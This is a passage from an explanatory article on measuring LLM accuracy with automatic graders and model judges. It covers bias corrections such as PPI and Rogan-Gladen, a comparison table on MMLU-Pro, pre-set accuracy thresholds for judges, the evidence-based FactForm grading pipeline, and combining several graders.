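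PPI is biased when the labelled responses have a different accuracy from the rest. The bias is that difference multiplied by s + l, so if s + l is 0.4, labelling an easier set on which the model scores 10 points higher would raise the estimate by 4 points. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it avoids this bias as long as the error rates stay the same. But easier questions may change the error rates too, so drawing the labelled sample from the benchmark itself is safer under either method.

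*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers that apply PPI to AI evaluation and notes that most assume a sampling plan fixed in advance. If annotators instead choose which model's answers to label next based on the results so far, the standard confidence intervals may no longer be valid.

#### A test with known answers

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared these methods on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, so the true accuracies were known. The table shows how many points Google's Gemma 3 12B scored above Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as the judge. Brackets give 95% intervals.

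| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates and twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

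In biology, correcting with shared error rates made an already wrong estimate much worse, and the corrected interval was well away from the true difference. The judge was far better at grading Qwen's responses than Gemma's (1 − s − l was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma). PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

The judge was unusually poor. Feng and colleagues' binary judge had a 1 − s − l of 0.775, so shared rates would distort its results less. But the mathematics results show that shared rates can mislead even when there is little sign of a problem. The judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner in what was nearly a tie.

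Fiedler recommends that a benchmark publish both error rates for every model, with intervals, and state how many labels it used and whether it shared them across models. If 1 − s − l is low or varies a lot between models, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than look for the most favourable method.

### Setting the standard before seeing the results

Researchers who see the results first can find a reason to prefer whichever grader produced better ones. They can prevent this by deciding in advance how accurate the grader must be and what they will do if it falls short.

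Tran did this, and kept containment as the main grader when the model judge fell below the threshold. The paper's main text gives neither the threshold nor the judge's score, so readers can't tell how far short the judge fell. Regrading also changed some results. For example, when Llama-3 8B received a retrieved sentence that lacked the answer, containment counted 12% of its errors as repaired. The figure was 16% using the judge's grades, which were checked by a full reading wherever the two graders disagreed.

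Two people later labelled 300 responses without seeing the automatic grades. On the 272 where both gave a clear verdict, they agreed 253 times, for a kappa of 0.86. This shows that people can apply the standard consistently, but their agreement with each other doesn't make up for the judge's failure.

Feng and colleagues set relative thresholds instead. FactForm had to have a lower balanced error than seven of the eight established graders, and its error could exceed the binary judge's by at most 0.01 at the upper end of the 95% interval. It passed easily, with an error 0.035 lower than the binary judge's (interval 0.019 to 0.050). It also had to be about as repeatable as each model judge, and it only just met that requirement against the binary judge.

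A relative bar shows which grader is better, but not whether the best one is good enough. Benchmark designers can set an absolute bar based on the differences between models they want to detect. If two models are both 70% accurate and their false rejection rates differ by 3 points, the grader creates a false gap of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points between their scores. To separate models that are 2 points apart, designers need a grader whose error rates vary less than that across models, or a correction for each model.

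### Combining graders

Correcting a total score doesn't change the individual grades, so it doesn't help anyone who uses those grades to test a hallucination detector. They need a more accurate grader, and combining several grading methods is one way to build it.

Using exact match as a first pass saves calls to a model judge but doesn't correct the judge's errors on the remaining responses. On the 624 responses Feng and colleagues used for development, a binary judge with only the references made 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections, mostly where the references were incomplete. A second judge with the same references would have the same blind spot, so FactForm adds outside evidence:

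1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, and a second call condenses the results into a short note. Neither call includes the response, so it can't influence the evidence.
2. A judge fills in a form. It records whether the response commits to one answer, whether that answer matches a reference and, if it doesn't fully match, whether the note supports it. If the note doesn't settle a non-matching answer, the judge uses its own knowledge.
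3. The judge also checks for a material error, meaning a false statement about the very thing the question asks.
4. A program converts the form into a score. A match or a supported answer gets 1, a contradicted one gets 0, and several answers without a choice between them get 0.25. A material error multiplies the score by 0.25.

The judge's overall estimate of whether the response is correct also makes up 10% of the final score. The next table shows the results of applying the rules to the five World Cup responses without this estimate.

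| No. | Response | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wout Weghorst" | Matches the reference | 1 |
| 2 | "Weghorst" | Matches the reference | 1 |
| 3 | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | Several answers, or a match with a material error | 0.25 |
| 4 | "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | Different answer, contradicted by the note | 0 |
| 5 | "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | Matches, and the false claim is outside the question | 1 |

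The evidence reduces grading errors where the references are inadequate, but can increase them where the references are sound. On responses that EVOUNA marks incorrect, FactForm's balanced error was 0.156, about half that of the reference-only judges. On responses that EVOUNA marks correct, FactForm's balanced error was 0.244, compared with 0.192 for the binary judge. In one case, FactForm accepted the wrong answer "9" after a loosely worded note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per response, compared with $0.0008 for a judge, or roughly $15 instead of $3.50 to grade a single model's answers to SimpleQA.

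A panel of judges reduces random errors but not shared ones. If three judges each wrongly reject 10% of correct responses and their errors are independent, a majority vote rejects only 2.8%. If all three reject the same responses because they share an incomplete reference list, the vote still rejects 10%.

People can also review only the responses on which graders disagree. In Feng and colleagues' sample, that would have meant reading 167 responses instead of 998. But this misses errors that all the graders make. If containment and a reference-only judge both wrongly reject "Columbus" because the stored answer is "Cleveland", nobody reviews the response. The graders should draw on different information to make shared errors less likely. People should also label a random sample of the responses on which the graders agree, to estimate how many errors remain.
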